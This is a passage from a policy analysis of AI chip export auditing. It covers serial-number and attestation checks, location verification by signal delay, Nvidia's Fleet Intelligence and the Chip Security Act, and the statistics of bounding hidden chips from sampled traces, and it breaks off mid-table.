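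Operators also move servers between their own sites without selling or leasing them. Avellar and Grunewald include internal transfer forms among the papers to check, but a company writes these itself and could backdate one to claim that almost any missing server was in transit. It would be safer to require operators to report a move before it starts, with the carrier's name and the expected arrival date. If the server is on a lorry when the inspector arrives, someone can then check it at its destination.

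### What commodity certification offers

Avellar and Grunewald compare their document check to the chain-of-custody schemes used for sustainable commodities, in which a certifier attests that every firm in the supply chain meets certain standards. These schemes can lose track of certified goods once they are mixed with ordinary ones, a problem that chips largely avoid. For example, a cocoa processor that buys 100 tonnes of certified beans and 900 tonnes of ordinary ones may find it too expensive to keep them apart. Under a method called mass balance, it can mix them and sell 100 tonnes of the result as certified. The auditor checks that certified sales do not exceed certified purchases, but nobody knows where the certified beans went.

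The balancing check on a reseller works the same way and has the same limitation. Some schemes do keep certified goods separate all the way to the buyer. This costs a lot for beans but much less for servers, because each server already has a serial number. An agreement on chips should therefore require serial numbers wherever possible and use balancing as an additional check.

European farm exports are a closer precedent for proving where goods ended up. The European Union paid exporters refunds that depended on the destination, so exporters needed proof that their goods had arrived. Private supervisory agencies played a crucial part in providing it. In 2001, the EU's Court of Auditors found deficiencies in this system. At the time, the conditions for approving and supervising the agencies were only in a working document with no legal force, as the European Commission (2002) acknowledged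 when it adopted a regulation on them.

A chip audit could repeat that mistake if it accepted private certificates without controlling who issued them. Under the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposal, importers would hire their own auditors, so an auditor who reports a diversion may lose a client. The institute would have the bureau accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalise any who did not follow them. This should deter auditors from skipping inspections, but an auditor could make every planned visit and still ignore a discrepancy that might harm the client. An agreement between rival governments would be safer if the inspectorate assigned the auditors and paid them from a fee on every chip sold.

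## Inspecting the chip at the end of a trace

In the Kuala Lumpur example, the drawn chip is in a particular server at a particular data centre, according to the records, and an inspector must check this. The trace is clean only if the chip in the server is the one drawn, it works, it was at the site before anyone knew about the visit, and it has not already been counted in another trace.

### Serial numbers and the Super Micro case

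The simplest test is to read the serial numbers on the server and the chip and compare them with the list. This takes a few minutes and will expose an operator that sold its chips and made no effort to hide it. It won't stop a serious smuggler, because anyone with a label printer can copy a serial number.

In the 2026 Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors in this way, by labelling non-working replicas to pass as servers that had already gone to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment also alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

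Reading the serial numbers would not have exposed the replicas, because the stickers were made to match the missing servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the company's representatives against names and credentials submitted beforehand, which might have caught the impostor but not the replicas. They also recommend examining stickers for tampering and testing whether the equipment works. These replicas did not work, so an inspector who tried to switch one on would have discovered the substitution.

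A better-prepared smuggler would leave working servers with cheaper chips inside. The inspector therefore also needs a test that only the drawn chip can pass.

### The chip's own signature

Each advanced AI chip contains a different secret cryptographic key, which it can use to prove its identity in a process called attestation. The inspector's laptop sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs the number with its secret key. The laptop then checks the signature against the chip's public key, which the auditor can store in the sampling list beside the serial number. A replica can't produce the signature because it doesn't have the secret key, and an answer recorded on an earlier visit won't match the new number.

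A smuggler might try to get around this by hiding a radio or network link in the replica. The replica could then forward the random number to the real chip in another country and pass back a valid signature. To prevent this, the inspector should disconnect the server from all networks, open the case and connect the laptop by cable. Timing the answer also helps, though much less if the real chip is in the next building. If the chip is 3,000 km away, the signal needs 20 milliseconds to get there and back even at the speed of light.

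Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first and then confirming with attestation, because attestation takes more time and equipment. That makes sense for an inspector checking a whole data centre. When the inspector has travelled to see one sampled chip, attestation adds little to the total time and effort, so every trace should include the attestation signature.

The parties also have to trust the public keys. If Nvidia alone keeps the record of which key belongs to which chip, the Chinese government may worry that Nvidia could register a false key to help an American company hide chips. To address this, inspectors from both sides could record each public key at the packaging plant, before the chip is sold.

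If a chip has no usable key, the inspector can run a short calculation on it and measure the speed. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so a relabelled A100 would be easy to spot. But this test only identifies the model, so a different H100 with a false label would pass.

### One chip, two traces

Suppose an operator should have 2,000 accelerators but has secretly sold 500. When the auditor draws one of the missing chips, the operator puts the missing chip's serial number on one of the remaining 1,500 and shows that chip to the inspector. If the auditor later draws the substitute under its own number, the operator changes the label back and uses the same chip to close a second trace.

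A signature stops a chip from appearing under another chip's number, because each key matches only one row of the list. For chips without a usable key, the inspector can close the server with a numbered seal that breaks if anyone opens the server. Removing the chip to show it under another number would leave a broken seal.

Seals would occasionally interfere with repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If an audit sealed 3,000 servers with eight chips each, about 108 of the 24,000 chips would need replacing each year. The operator would have to call an inspector for each repair, or send video of it and have the server resealed later.

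Inspectors can also visit all the drawn chips held by one operator at nearly the same time. If two sites are six hours apart by road and inspectors are at both by 9 a.m., the operator can't drive a chip from one to the other between inspections. This takes more inspectors at once, but it doesn't restrict repairs afterwards.

A simpler way to evade both signatures and simultaneous visits is to move a chip to a secret data centre and bring it back for the inspection. The chip will pass because it is the right one, it works, and its signature is valid. To prevent this, the inspector has to arrive before the operator can fetch the chip, which may mean giving a few hours' notice or none. The inspector should also reveal the serial number only after arriving. If 400 of a site's 10,000 chips are in the secret data centre, the operator would then have to bring back all 400 to be sure of passing.

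### Proving that a chip was destroyed

A recycler's certificate is weak proof that a chip was scrapped, since a smuggler can forge or buy one. The inspector needs to identify the chip and then watch it being destroyed. The destruction should include the accelerator package itself, because an owner could remove it from its board and shred only the board.

Broken chips are harder to identify because many can't produce a signature. An owner could put a working chip's serial number on a broken one, have the broken one shredded, and secretly keep the working one. The inspector can compare the markings on the package with the factory's records, and the maker may be able to read the chip's internal identifier in a laboratory. If neither is possible, the auditor shouldn't treat the destruction as proven.

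An inspector doesn't have to attend every chip failure, because the operator can keep dead chips in a locked cabinet until the next visit. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, an operator with 10,000 accelerators would have about 45 dead chips a year, few enough to fit in one cabinet. If the operator reported 500, the auditor should ask why its chips fail more than ten times as often.

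### Five ways to inspect

An inspector doesn't always have to travel to check where a chip is. Avellar and Grunewald rate five ways to check a chip's location for export enforcement. The table adds whether each method works for chips that are in storage or switched off.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main cost | Stored or switched-off chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | High | Invasive | Inspectors' time and travel | Yes, if the inspector can power them |
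| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Cameras and secure video links | Shows boxes and labels only |
| Video walkthrough directed by the auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staff time at the site | Yes, if staff power them on camera |
| Short-notice request to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff | Yes |
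| Location check by signal delay | High | Not invasive | Software update and a network of servers | No |

Site visits allow every test described so far, but they are expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. Visits can be useful even without a list of serial numbers. If a company claims to have 10,000 accelerators in a building that could not hold or power them, it has probably moved some elsewhere.

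Arms control inspectors have used fixed cameras before. The IAEA watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and the United Nations installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. The main new danger is a fake video feed made with AI. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another and having each one identify itself with a cryptographic certificate. Laser scanners could also detect movement around the racks, so a cheat would have to fool two kinds of sensor. But the IAEA's cameras are not for sale, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the commercial model they found records its location and the time in its footage.

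In a video walkthrough, the site's staff carry the camera and the auditor tells them where to go. The auditor can make the feed harder to fake by asking for things the staff couldn't have prepared for, such as holding up a code or opening a particular server. But a good replica looks as convincing on video as it does in person, so the auditor should also have the staff switch the server on and obtain a signature. Even then, the auditor can't be sure the signature came from the chip on the screen.

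An owner who receives a return request sends the sampled chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald would start in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The embassies would need staff who can recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. Owners could borrow a replacement from a reserve stock while their chip is away. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more should be easy. It may be harder in newer machines with 72 accelerators in one rack.

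These ratings apply to export controls, where the main question is whether a chip is still in the right country. The ratings change if a government might be hiding chips on its own territory. It could take a chip out of a secret data centre 50 km from the declared one, send it to the inspectors on time and put it back a week later, so a return request would produce a clean trace for a hidden chip. Under an agreement between the United States and China, site visits at very short notice would be safer, with cameras watching the chips between visits.

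### Measuring distance by signal delay

In a location check, a trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a message from a known place. The chip signs its reply, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The signal went there and back in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. That rules out mainland China, whose nearest point is about 2,000 km from the city. The chip could still be in Singapore or much of Thailand, and the reply time can't identify the building. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

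The 2025 Transformer article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite navigation isn't a good substitute because its signals are too weak to reach chips inside data centres and are easy to fake. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the delay check on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure would buy about 300 H100s at $40,000 each.

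Smugglers could try to defeat the check by sending the reply over a long route, which would hide the chip's location but could not make it look closer. Private fibre links could make a chip look closer than it is if the system assumes all signals travel at ordinary internet speeds. A system that relies only on the speed of light avoids this error but gives a larger area where the chip might be. Someone who controlled a landmark could also report false times. Avellar and Grunewald's remedies include building many landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a specific location.

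A chip in a box or a switched-off server can't respond. This is a serious limitation because smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer. Storage can also hold many chips, such as Nvidia's reported stock of 700,000 unsold H200s. An inspector can open randomly chosen boxes, test the chips in a spare server and reseal the boxes. On later visits, the inspector only needs to check most of the seals.

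### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia said that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the company would continue its own checks at customers' sites.

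Nvidia originally designed the software to help operators run their data centres. A small program on each server reports which chips are installed and how they are performing, including power use, temperature and errors. It can also check, daily or on request, that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. In its technical description, Nvidia says the chip signs measurements of its own state and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values.

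This check would have exposed non-working replicas, but the software supports it only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The 100,000 chips covered are also less than 2% of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell accelerators that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025.

It is also unclear how the software establishes where a chip is. The software groups machines by the site where they were enrolled, according to Nvidia's technical description, which doesn't explain how an outsider could confirm the site. Nvidia has been developing a location check based on signal delays, according to Avellar and Grunewald, but it didn't say in its November statement whether neoclouds must use the check. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement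 starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to customers who refuse.

Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a smuggler could leave the software off when it was optional. The new rule makes this harder for neoclouds, but a shell company that buys servers for resale may not count as one. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a recent case in which Blackwell servers turned up in a Shanghai data centre after their manufacturer had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. If that customer had been required to run the software and had switched it off, the servers would have stopped reporting, but somebody would still have had to notice and send an inspector.

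The software would be most useful to an auditor between visits. A sampled chip that has stopped reporting deserves an early inspection, but one that reports normally still needs a random chance of being inspected in person.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

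In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. She cited unnamed sources. The defence bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

The act might not require location checks. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) read the committee's version as potentially allowing on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. A legal attestation is a company's formal statement about its chips, so a smuggler willing to forge an invoice would probably sign a false one too. Eastland says the final version would allow either location tracking or inventory monitoring. How useful the act is to auditors will therefore depend largely on which options the Commerce Department chooses.

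The post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a self-described non-expert, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" on-site audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, because an operator that knows the audit date can bring its hidden chips back. The department could fix this in its rules without changing the law. Rehman also criticises giving the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

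### Security, privacy and cost

Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them. But Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) notes that the location bill then before Congress did not require kill switches. A location check needs only a signed reply and a clock. Fleet Intelligence can read a server's data but can't change its settings, and Nvidia has published its code so that customers can inspect it. Any extra software still gives attackers another target, so customers with very sensitive work might reasonably prefer a visit from an inspector.

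Visits and monitoring can both reveal business secrets: a data centre's floor plan may be sensitive, and power readings can show how busy a company's machines are. An auditor who only wants to find one chip doesn't need this information, so the operator can cover the surrounding racks during a visit, and an agreement can limit remote reports to the chip's identity, its location and the result of the integrity check. A delay check reveals even less, since it gives only a rough distance and doesn't expose the data the chip is processing.

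Foreign customers may still distrust chips that report to an American company. Transformer mentions the concern that tracking could push customers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although it judged in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind. An agreement that also covered Chinese chips would remove most of this incentive, because buyers could not avoid inspection by changing supplier.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation.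 But about two weeks after that report, it announced that it would require neoclouds to use software that verifies their chips' locations, which makes it hard to argue that all forms of tracking are infeasible.

The cost to industry also looks manageable. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill's burden on private companies to stay below the statutory threshold for costly mandates. The delay check may not need new chips either. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, according to the company's documentation.

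## Reading a result with failed, unfinished or false traces

In an audit of several thousand traces, some will probably fail. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 3.3% of a world stock of 20 million. If all of those chips are still hidden and the auditor samples chips in proportion to their computing power, about 100 of 3,000 traces will fail. The auditor therefore needs a way to bound hidden computing power even when some traces fail.

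### Failed traces

The method is the same as for a clean audit. The auditor looks for the hidden share at which a result this good, or better, would have had only a 5% chance. If n traces produce k failures, and m stands for n × p, the number of failures to expect at hidden share p, the bound is the p that solves

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05

The left side approximates the chance of k or fewer failures with the Poisson formula, which works well when p is small. With no failures, only the 1 remains in the brackets and m is about 3.0, which gives the rule of three.

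| Failed traces | Bound at 95% confidence | After 3,000 traces | Hidden chips in a stock of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.21% | 2,100 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.26% | 2,600 |

One failure raises the bound by more than half, but the audit is still useful. Even 100 failures in 3,000 traces would give a bound of about 3.9%. The auditor has to fix the number of traces in advance but doesn't have to set a limit on failures, because the formula gives a valid bound for any number of them.

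Failures also put a lower limit on the hidden share, which a clean audit can't do. Three failures in 3,000 traces suggest that about 1,000 of the million chips are hidden, and the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 270 are.

Financial auditors read their samples in a similar way. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American public companies, gives the example of an auditor who tests 60 transactions and can tolerate an error rate of 5%. The auditor might accept a sample with no errors and reject one with two or more. The exact upper limits on the error rate are 4.9% for no errors and about 10% for two. The example leaves out a single error, for which the limit is 7.7%, also too high for a strict 5% test.

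A failed trace still counts as failed even if the owner later produces the chip. Suppose an inspector finds an empty slot, and two days later the operator delivers the missing accelerator from an undeclared building. The auditor now knows where that chip is, but it was hidden when it was sampled, and it represents other hidden chips that were not sampled. The auditor should change the result only if evidence registered before the draw, such as a notice of a move to another declared site, shows that the chip was never hidden.

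### Investigating a failure

The formula treats a failed trace as one missing chip, but smugglers often move chips in batches. CNAS mentions a reported order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. On average, 3,000 draws from a list of 10 million chips would hit that batch less than once, so a single failure might be the only sign that 2,400 chips were missing.

Smugglers also reuse routes. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that followed a consistent pattern through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or $268,000 each on average, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. An investigator who found one such server missing would have good reason to check the same firms' other shipments.

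Avellar and Grunewald would follow up any late or missing chip with an investigation or a site visit. The follow-up would naturally start with the last firm known to have held the chip. FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), a British standard on audit sampling, offers a way to widen the search. If the errors in a sample share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may identify every item with that feature and check those too.

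The auditor has to keep these follow-up checks, like any targeted checks, out of the random sample. Suppose one of 3,000 random traces fails, and the auditor checks another 2,000 chips that the same reseller handled. If 399 of them are missing, pooling the results gives 400 failures in 5,000 checks, which would suggest that 8% of the world's chips are hidden, when the auditor has only shown that one reseller is corrupt. If all 2,000 chips are in place, pooling gives one failure in 5,000 and reduces the bound from 0.16% to 0.09%. This new bound is also wrong, because the extra checks covered only one reseller's customers.

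The investigation can still improve the result by recovering hidden chips. One failure in 3,000 traces limits the number of hidden chips to about 1,600 in a million. If investigators then find 400 of them and put them under inspection, at most about 1,200 can still be hidden. The auditor can subtract only chips that investigators have recovered. If the reseller's books show 400 chips missing but nobody knows where they are, those chips still count as hidden.

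A party with a failed trace may argue that it shouldn't count because it was a freak event, such as a theft by one employee. Financial auditors call such an error an "anomaly", which IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the sampling standard, defines as an error that is demonstrably not representative of the rest. Under the FRC text, an auditor may call an error an anomaly only in extremely rare cases, after extra work has given a high degree of certainty that the error doesn't affect the other items. The auditor can then leave it out of the projection but must still consider its effect.

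A chip audit would be safer without this exception. Every smuggling case has its own circumstances, so a government under suspicion will always be able to offer a reason to exclude a failed trace. It would also have a strong incentive to invent one, because excluding a single failure would cut the bound after 3,000 traces from 0.16% to 0.10%.

### Unfinished traces

Some traces will end at a closed company, a burnt-out warehouse or a firm that refuses to show its records. The safe rule is to count the chip in each of these cases as hidden.

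Election auditors use this rule for missing ballots. Officials list the number of ballots in each box, and the auditor draws ballots from that list. Suppose the draw selects the 142nd ballot in a box that turns out to hold only 140. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, tell the auditor to treat it as a ballot showing whatever would cast the most doubt on the announced result. They prove that the audit is then at least as likely to lead to a full recount of a wrong result as it would have been with an accurate list. *MERGE* (2024), a design for voting in person at remote locations, adopts the rule because paper ballots may be delayed or lost in the post.

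The financial standards are similar. Under the FRC text, an auditor who can't test an item, even by a suitable alternative method, must treat it as an error. The PCAOB says auditors testing a company's controls should ordinarily do the same, and should also consider why they couldn't test the item.

This rule can make the bound much looser. If 30 of 3,000 traces are unfinished and the rest are clean, the auditor puts k = 30 into the formula and gets a bound of about 1.4%, compared with 0.1% for a perfect result. In a stock of 1 million chips, the upper bound on hidden chips rises from 1,000 to 13,600.

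If the 30 traces were unfinished for reasons unrelated to smuggling, the auditor could safely drop them, because the other 2,970 would still be a fair sample, with a bound of 0.1%. But a smuggler can easily make this assumption false. Suppose 10,000 of the million chips are hidden, and the smuggler sold them all through companies that no longer exist. About 30 of the 3,000 traces will lead to those companies. If the auditor drops them, the auditor will report that at most 1,000 chips are hidden, when the true number is 10,000. Replacing them with 30 new draws doesn't help, because any new draw that lands on a hidden chip will also be unfinished and the auditor will replace it too.

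A drawn row should be replaced only if it doesn't represent a delivered chip. The FRC text gives the example of an auditor who is checking whether payments were authorised and draws a properly cancelled cheque. On a list of chips, the equivalent would be a duplicate row for a repaired chip, or a delivery that the maker cancelled before the chip left its warehouse. Proof that a row doesn't represent a delivered chip should come from records that the inspected party could not have changed after the draw. The replacement should be the next row in the random order, so that nobody can choose it.

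A trace is finished only when the auditor has found and inspected the chip. A fire may be a good reason for a reseller to have no invoices, but it doesn't show where the chip is. The agreement should set a deadline for finding and inspecting the chip, perhaps 60 days, because a chip that turns up after four months may have spent that time in a secret data centre.

The auditor doesn't have to pursue every unfinished trace. The PCAOB says an auditor need not examine a missing item if counting it as an error would leave the conclusion unchanged. If five of 3,000 traces are unfinished, counting them all as errors gives a bound of about 0.35%, which meets an agreement's 1% limit. But if all five ended at the same reseller, the auditor should still find out why.

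### Better records or more traces

Once a fixed share of traces is unfinished, a larger sample does little to improve the bound.

| Share of traces unfinished | Bound after 3,000 traces | Bound after 30,000 traces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.14% |
| 0.5% | 0.77% | 0.57% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

If 1% of traces are unfinished, the bound can't fall below 1%, however many traces the auditor makes. Another 27,000 traces would lower it from 1.4% to 1.1%. Finishing 15 of the original 30 unfinished traces would lower it to 0.77%, so it would be worth investigating each one thoroughly.

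Honest repairs alone could cause this problem. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 14 of 3,000 sampled chips will have failed in the past year. If operators threw them away without proof, those traces would be unfinished and the bound would be about 0.7%. Keeping dead chips for the next inspector would lower the bound more than thousands of extra draws would.

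### Inspections that miss some hidden chips

Auditors can see which traces failed or are unfinished, but a false clean trace looks like any other success. It occurs when the auditor draws a hidden chip and the inspector accepts a substitute.

If each inspection has an independent chance d of exposing a hidden unit, the bound for an audit with no failures rises to about 3/(nd). With d at 50%, the auditor would need 6,000 clean traces instead of 3,000 to reach a bound of 0.1%. If some traces have failed, the auditor divides the matching figure from the first table by d. One failure in 3,000 traces, with d at 80%, gives a bound of 4.7/(0.8 × 3,000), or about 0.2%.

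The auditor can estimate d by testing the inspectors. The two governments could set up 60 trial inspections in which the chip is a substitute, mixed with ordinary visits so that the inspectors don't know which are which. If the inspectors catch all 60, the auditor can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of such substitutes. The bound after 3,000 clean traces would then be about 0.105%, although the test adds its own 5% risk of error.

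These trials measure only how well inspectors catch the tricks that the testers thought of, and a real cheat will look for others. The PCAOB calls this kind of problem "nonsampling risk" and warns that an unsuitable procedure can fail even if the auditor applies it to every item.

### A deception that defeats every inspection

The formula 3/(nd) assumes that a cheat has to get lucky again at each inspection. A party may instead find one deception that always works, such as a flaw in the equipment that all the inspectors use. Let q be the probability that it has one. The chance of a clean audit at hidden share p is then

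q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

More traces shrink the second term towards zero but don't change the first, so confidence cannot exceed 1 − q, however large n is. The table shows the effect on an audit that aims for a 1% bound, if inspections are otherwise perfect.

| q | Confidence after 299 clean traces | Highest possible confidence | Traces needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 94% | 99% | 320 |
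| 2% | 93% | 98% | 347 |
| 4% | 91% | 96% | 455 |
| 5% | 90% | 95% | No number is enough |
| 10% | 86% | 90% | No number is enough |

A small q is easy to offset, but the target becomes impossible to meet when q reaches 5%. Nobody can calculate q from the traces, because a party that deceives inspectors perfectly produces the same results as an honest one. The value of q is therefore a judgement about the inspection method, and the two governments may disagree on it.

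*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies the same problem in police identity parades. In its model, a witness at a fair parade picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. There is a 1% chance that the parade is biased, in which case 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect had a 50% chance of being guilty beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95% certain. After the first few, each further identification weakens the case against him, because fair parades rarely produce so much agreement. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

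More clean traces would not normally count against an honest party, because its chips should pass every time. But if long experience shows that 1% of traces are unfinished even among honest firms, the chance that an honest party would complete all 3,000 is less than one in ten trillion. If a party did so, the auditor should ask whether somebody had fabricated the paperwork. This is another reason to publish the number of unfinished traces for each country and type of firm, so that auditors know what a normal result looks like.

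### Different methods and different teams

The best way to reduce q is to use inspection methods that are unlikely to fail together. Suppose a cheat has a 5% chance of defeating the cryptographic signature check everywhere, and an independent 5% chance of defeating a physical comparison with the factory's records. The chance of defeating both is 0.25%.

The auditor could use one method for half of the traces and the other for the rest. If 0.3% of chips are hidden and all 3,000 traces use signatures, the confidence is just under 95% and can't go higher. With the traces split, it rises to 99.6%. If something goes wrong, the cheater has most likely defeated only one method, and the other 1,500 traces still have about a 99% chance of hitting a hidden chip. Using both methods on every chip would give slightly more confidence, at a higher cost per visit.

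Using different teams protects against a bribed or careless inspector. The auditor should assign teams at random after drawing the sample. If one team always covered Malaysia, a cheat that had bribed that team would record all its hidden chips as belonging to Malaysian firms.

The benefit depends on whether the methods are independent. If both rely on the same database of chip identities, someone who can alter it may be able to defeat both. Suppose half of the deceptions that defeat the signature check also defeat the physical one. The chance that both fail is then 2.5%, rather than the 0.25% it would be if they were independent, and confidence can't exceed 97.5%.

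PCAOB describes a model that multiplies risks across different kinds of check. If an auditor will accept a 5% risk of missing a serious error, and other checks would miss it half the time, the sample can have a 10% risk of missing it. For a chip audit with a 1% bound, that would cut the number of clean traces needed from 299 to 230. PCAOB cautions that the model isn't meant to be a complete formula, and the multiplication is valid only if the checks fail independently. An auditor who used it to trace fewer chips would need good evidence that a deception that got past the inspectors would not also get past the other checks.

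### How long a bound lasts

A bound goes out of date because owners can move chips after the inspection, so an audit in one week each year leaves the other 51 weeks uncovered. Spreading the draws over the year, on dates that the owners can't predict, is better. PCAOB similarly advises that samples for testing a company's controls should ideally be able to include items from the whole period. With 3,000 traces a year, the auditor would make about 250 a month. If a party hid 1% of its chips for a single month, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them would be drawn.

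Inspected chips also have to remain eligible for later samples. If the auditor never selected the same chip twice, the owner could sell a chip right after its inspection without risking detection.

An auditor can combine results from several years, but the combined figure limits only the average hidden share over those years. Suppose there are 1 million chips and the auditor completes 1,000 clean traces a year for three years. Each year's bound on the hidden share is 0.3%, and treating the 3,000 traces as one sample gives a bound of 0.1% on the three-year average. The share could still have been zero for two years and 0.3% in the third.

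The combined sample says more about chips that have been hidden for a long time, because every audit had a chance to find them.

| When a cheat hid the chips | Clean traces that could have found them | Limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first audit | 3,000 | 1,000 chips |
| Between the first and second | 2,000 | 1,500 chips |
| Between the second and third | 1,000 | 3,000 chips |
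| After the third | 0 | None |

The table assumes that each audit takes place on a single date and that hidden chips stay hidden. The overall limit on the date of the third audit is 3,000 chips, because the auditor cannot rule out that they all disappeared recently. To reduce that figure, the auditor needs more traces in the latest year or other evidence that chips have not moved, such as unbroken seals.

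Repeated audits still strongly deter a party that wants to keep a hidden data centre running. If it hides 0.3% of its chips throughout, it has a 5% chance of escaping each audit but only about one chance in 8,000 of escaping all three. These odds assume that each audit has an independent chance of catching it. A deception that defeats every inspection in one year's audit would also work in the other two, unless the inspectors changed their methods in between.

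### A complete calculation

The corrections are easier to judge together. In the earlier factory example, makers delivered 950,000 accelerators but only 940,000 were on the list. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 listed units and gets 2,970 clean traces and 30 unfinished ones. Trials suggest that inspections expose 80% of hidden chips. The two governments also agree to allow a 2% chance that the other side has a deception that defeats every inspection.

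The 30 unfinished traces give m = 40.7 in the formula, so the bound would be 40.7/3,000, or about 1.4%, if inspections were perfect. Dividing by 0.8 to account for imperfect inspections gives 1.7%, or about 15,900 of the listed chips. Adding the 10,000 unlisted chips brings the limit to 25,900. To keep 95% confidence despite the 2% chance of a complete deception, the auditor has to lower the 5% in the formula to 3.1%, which raises m to 42.2 and the limit to 26,500.

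| Corrections included | Limit on hidden chips | Share of 950,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (complete list, 3,000 clean traces, perfect inspections) | 950 | 0.1% |
| 30 unfinished traces | 12,900 | 1.4% |
| Also inspections that expose 80% of hidden chips | 16,100 | 1.7% |
| Also 10,000 chips missing from the list | 25,900 | 2.7% |
| Also a 2% chance of a complete deception | 26,500 | 2.8% |

The final limit is 28 times the ideal one. Nearly all of the increase comes from the unfinished traces and the gap in the list.

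The auditor could also handle the gap with a method from Bañuelos and Stark, adding 10,000 blank rows to the list and counting any draw that lands on one as a hidden chip. This works well in an election, where a few missing ballots matter little if the winner has a large majority. It is less suitable here because chance can make the gap look bigger than it is. Even if every other trace were clean and all inspections were perfect, about 32 draws would land on blank rows, and the limit would be about 13,600 chips. Adding the known gap directly would give a limit of 10,900.

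Increasing the number of traces from 3,000 to 30,000, with the same flaws, would lower the limit in the full calculation only from 26,500 chips to 23,100. If the auditor instead kept to 3,000 traces but found 9,000 of the missing list entries before the draw and finished all but three of the traces, the limit would fall to about 4,350 chips, or 0.5%. If each chip is equal to one H100, this smaller audit would meet the target of 5,000 that leaves room for hidden use of declared machines, while the audit with 30,000 traces would not.

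## Choosing the bound and the confidence, and what the audit costs

Whether 3,000 traces are enough depends on how many hidden chips would matter. The examples so far have used a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 5,000 to leave room for hidden use of declared machines. A real agreement would need its own figure, which depends mostly on what the agreement forbids.

### From hidden chips to traces

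The auditor sets the bound by dividing the number of hidden chips that would matter by the world stock, then calculates how many clean traces that bound requires. Epoch AI put the stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026, so 20,000 hidden H100-equivalents would be 0.1%. The table gives the number of traces needed for 95% confidence, assuming every trace is sound and the auditor selects chips in proportion to their computing power.

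| Hidden H100-equivalents that would matter | Bound | Clean traces |
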